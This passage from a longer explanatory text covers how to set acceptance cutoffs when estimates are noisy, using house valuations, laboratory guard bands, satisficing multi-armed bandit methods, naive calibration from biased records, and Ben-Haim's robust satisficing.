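The last rule accepts as many bad houses as a single valuation with a cutoff of 2 does, but about 40% more good ones. It requires 240 extra valuations instead of 1,000.

Averaging valuations works because the average is more reliable than a single valuation. If one surveyor values a house at 2, its expected true value is 1 and it has an even chance of being acceptable. If a second surveyor also values it at 2, the average is still 2, but the expected true value rises to 1.33 and the chance of a shortfall falls from 50% to 28%.

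As with a second set of code tests, this works only if the two surveyors don't share the same blind spots.

Testing laboratories sometimes build a second measurement into their rules. In one UKAS example, a pressure must not exceed 120 kilopascals. If the measurement is precise enough, a reading up to 120 passes, a reading above 130 fails, and the laboratory retests anything in between. This rule retests items that narrowly failed, whereas a buyer worried about shortfalls needs to retest the houses that narrowly passed.

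Research on *multi-armed bandits* extends repeated testing to problems where a chooser repeatedly picks from a set of options and sees a noisy reward each time. For example, a shop might try different stock levels until it finds one that keeps its shelves full often enough. Feng, Ma and Zhu (2025), in *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits*, measure performance by adding up how far each choice's true average reward falls below the threshold, with choices above the threshold adding nothing.

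Their method, SELECT, works in rounds:

1. Run a standard learning algorithm for a while, and pick one of the options it tried at random. As the rounds get longer, this candidate tends to be closer to the best option.
2. Try the candidate a fixed number of times to get a reasonably precise average.
3. Keep choosing it as long as its average reward, minus a safety margin, is at least the threshold. If it drops below, start a new round.

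The safety margin is a guard band that shrinks as the candidate gets more trials. After n trials it is √(4 ln n / n), for noise with a standard deviation of at most about 1. That is 0.43 after 100 trials, 0.17 after 1,000 and 0.06 after 10,000. The second step prevents the method from dropping a good candidate just because its margin is still wide after too few trials.

If at least one option clears the threshold, the expected total shortfall under SELECT stays below a fixed limit, however long the process runs. This guarantee depends on SELECT continuing to check throughout. A chooser who tested for a while and then committed for good might settle on an unacceptable option, and her losses would then grow with every later choice.

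The limit on total shortfall is larger when the best option is only slightly above the threshold. Earlier methods had trouble with unacceptable options just below the threshold, because it takes many trials to tell them apart from acceptable ones. SELECT avoids this by requiring clear evidence that an option is good, rather than clear evidence that it is bad. As a result, it may abandon options that are only just acceptable.

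Reverdy, Srivastava and Leonard (2015), in *Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems*, separate two requirements that the word "satisficing" combines. *Satisfaction* means that the option's average reward is above the threshold, and *sufficiency* means that the chooser is confident enough that it is. A naive satisficer specifies only satisfaction, while the buyer who tolerates a 5% risk specifies both.

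The second demand affects how long the chooser must keep experimenting. If she insists on certainty, she has to keep exploring, with the number of trials of bad options growing at least in proportion to the logarithm of time. If a fixed level of confidence is enough, she can stop after a finite number of trials. Reverdy and colleagues cite a result for finding an option within a distance ε of the best one, with a chance of error of at most δ. The number of trials must grow at least in proportion to

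(1/ε²) · log(1/δ)

Halving the distance therefore quadruples the number of trials needed, whereas cutting the chance of error from 5% to 0.25% only doubles it. Repeated measurement can give high confidence with fairly few extra trials, but it takes many to tell apart options of nearly equal value.

An option's average reward can differ from its reward on a particular occasion. A restaurant whose meals are good enough on average can still serve a bad one tonight. Someone who needs every meal to be acceptable has to allow for variation between meals as well as her uncertainty about the average.

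### When the option distribution is unknown

The corrected cutoffs depend on m and r, which the buyer also has to estimate. In the running example the calibrated cutoff is 2t − m, so if she overestimates the average, m, by 0.5, she sets the cutoff 0.5 too low. A house that just passes then has a 64% chance of falling short instead of 50%. If she estimates m from ten earlier valuations, she will typically be off by about 0.45.

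Estimating how much the options vary is harder, because noise makes the estimates more spread out than the true values. If she knows e, she can subtract e² from the variance of the estimates to find s². The OIML guide instead recommends that an inspector who has measured a sample of items add the measurement variance to the variance of the measured values. This is because the guide treats each measured value as the best estimate of that item and then allows for its uncertainty.

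Adding the error variance instead of subtracting it makes almost no difference when the measurements are precise, but it matters when they are noisy. In the running example, the valuations have a variance of 2 and the error variance is 1. Adding them gives 3 for the variance of true values, when the correct figure is 1. The buyer would then calculate a reliability of 0.75 and a calibrated cutoff of 1.33, and a house that just cleared that cutoff would have a 68% chance of falling short. The guide's resistor factory avoids the problem by using a far more accurate meter to measure its sample.

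The size of the noise may also be uncertain. In another of the guide's examples, a laboratory tests animals for the steroid nandrolone, which has a limit of 2 micrograms per litre, and estimates its measurement error from only ten samples. To be 95% sure that an animal is over the limit, the laboratory uses a guard band of 1.83 times the estimated error instead of 1.645. The larger multiplier allows for the small sample, but not for how common high levels are among the animals tested.

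A chooser who knows none of these quantities might try to learn from experience. Antler and Bachi (2022) show in *Naive Calibration* how this can go wrong. In their example, an entrepreneur's projects cost 0.4 each and bring in revenues spread evenly between 0 and 1. Her estimate of a project's revenue is exactly right with probability p. Otherwise it is a random number between 0 and 1, unrelated to the project.

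Suppose p is 0.5. She first accepts every project estimated at 0.4 or more. The accepted projects have an average estimate of 0.7 but an average revenue of only 0.6, so she concludes that her estimates are 0.1 too high and raises the cutoff to 0.5. The projects that pass the new cutoff fall short of their estimates by 0.125 on average, so she raises it again to 0.525, which is 0.125 above the original 0.4.

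Each increase in the cutoff is a quarter of the one before, and the cutoff settles at 0.533. In general, the limit is 0.8/(1 + p). At the limit, the average disappointment in her records equals the correction she is making, so she has no reason to change it.

The right cutoff is 0.3, lower than the one she started with. The cost of 0.4 is below the average revenue of 0.5, so, because of regression toward the mean, projects with low estimates tend to earn more than estimated. Her records led her to raise the cutoff instead. By a calculation from the example, this lowers her average profit per project considered from 0.12 to 0.109, so she would have earned more by ignoring her records.

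She mistakenly subtracts the same amount from every estimate. Overestimation is larger for high estimates than for those near the cutoff, so the average overestimate across all accepted projects is too large a correction for projects near the cutoff. The correction is also too large when the threshold is high. If the house buyer in the running example corrected her cutoff this way, it would settle at about 2.56 instead of 2, and only 3.5% of houses would pass instead of 8%.

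Antler and Bachi consider a group in which some people know how estimates relate to outcomes and the others apply the naive correction to records the whole group shares. The informed people's choices make these records less misleading, but some bias remains even when almost everyone is informed.

The entrepreneur can still use her records of accepted projects to estimate the correct cutoff by fitting a straight line to revenue against estimate. Choosing projects by their estimates removes the low estimates from her records, but it doesn't change the average revenue at each estimate that remains. In the example, the line is 0.25 + 0.5x, which reaches the cost of 0.4 at x = 0.3, the correct cutoff. This works only if the same line holds below the estimates she has accepted so far, which she could check by occasionally accepting a project slightly below her cutoff.

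### Doing without probabilities

Ben-Haim accepts that choosing by expected true value removes the optimizer's curse, but questions where the necessary probabilities would come from. He proposes *robust satisficing* instead, in which the chooser sets a minimum value and looks for the option that can tolerate the largest error in the estimates and still meet that minimum.

For a single option this robustness is

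(estimate − threshold) / uncertainty

The uncertainty is a scale for how wrong the estimate could be, and doesn't need to be a standard deviation. An option estimated exactly at the threshold has zero robustness, because any error in the wrong direction would mean it is unacceptable. This matches the advice to distrust options that barely pass, without assuming anything about how good the other options are.

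The rule can rank an option above one with a higher estimate. With a threshold of 1, a house estimated at 2 with an uncertainty of 0.5 has a robustness of 2, while one estimated at 3 with an uncertainty of 2 has a robustness of 1. If the uncertainties are standard deviations of normal noise and the true values are distributed as in the running example, the first house has a 9% chance of falling short and the second a 67% chance, so the rule ranks them correctly.

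But requiring a robustness of 2 is the same as using a guard band of twice the uncertainty, and it has the same weakness. A house valued at 5 with an uncertainty of 2 also has a robustness of 2, yet it has a 50% chance of falling short, compared with 9% for the house valued at 2.

Ben-Haim presents a theorem that, "under fairly general conditions", the more robust option is also more likely to succeed. The two equally robust houses don't meet those conditions, because their estimates are uncalibrated and differ in reliability. A buyer who has records of similar houses can calibrate the valuations first. If she has no such records, she can at least compare the houses by robustness, which accounts for the size of the possible errors.
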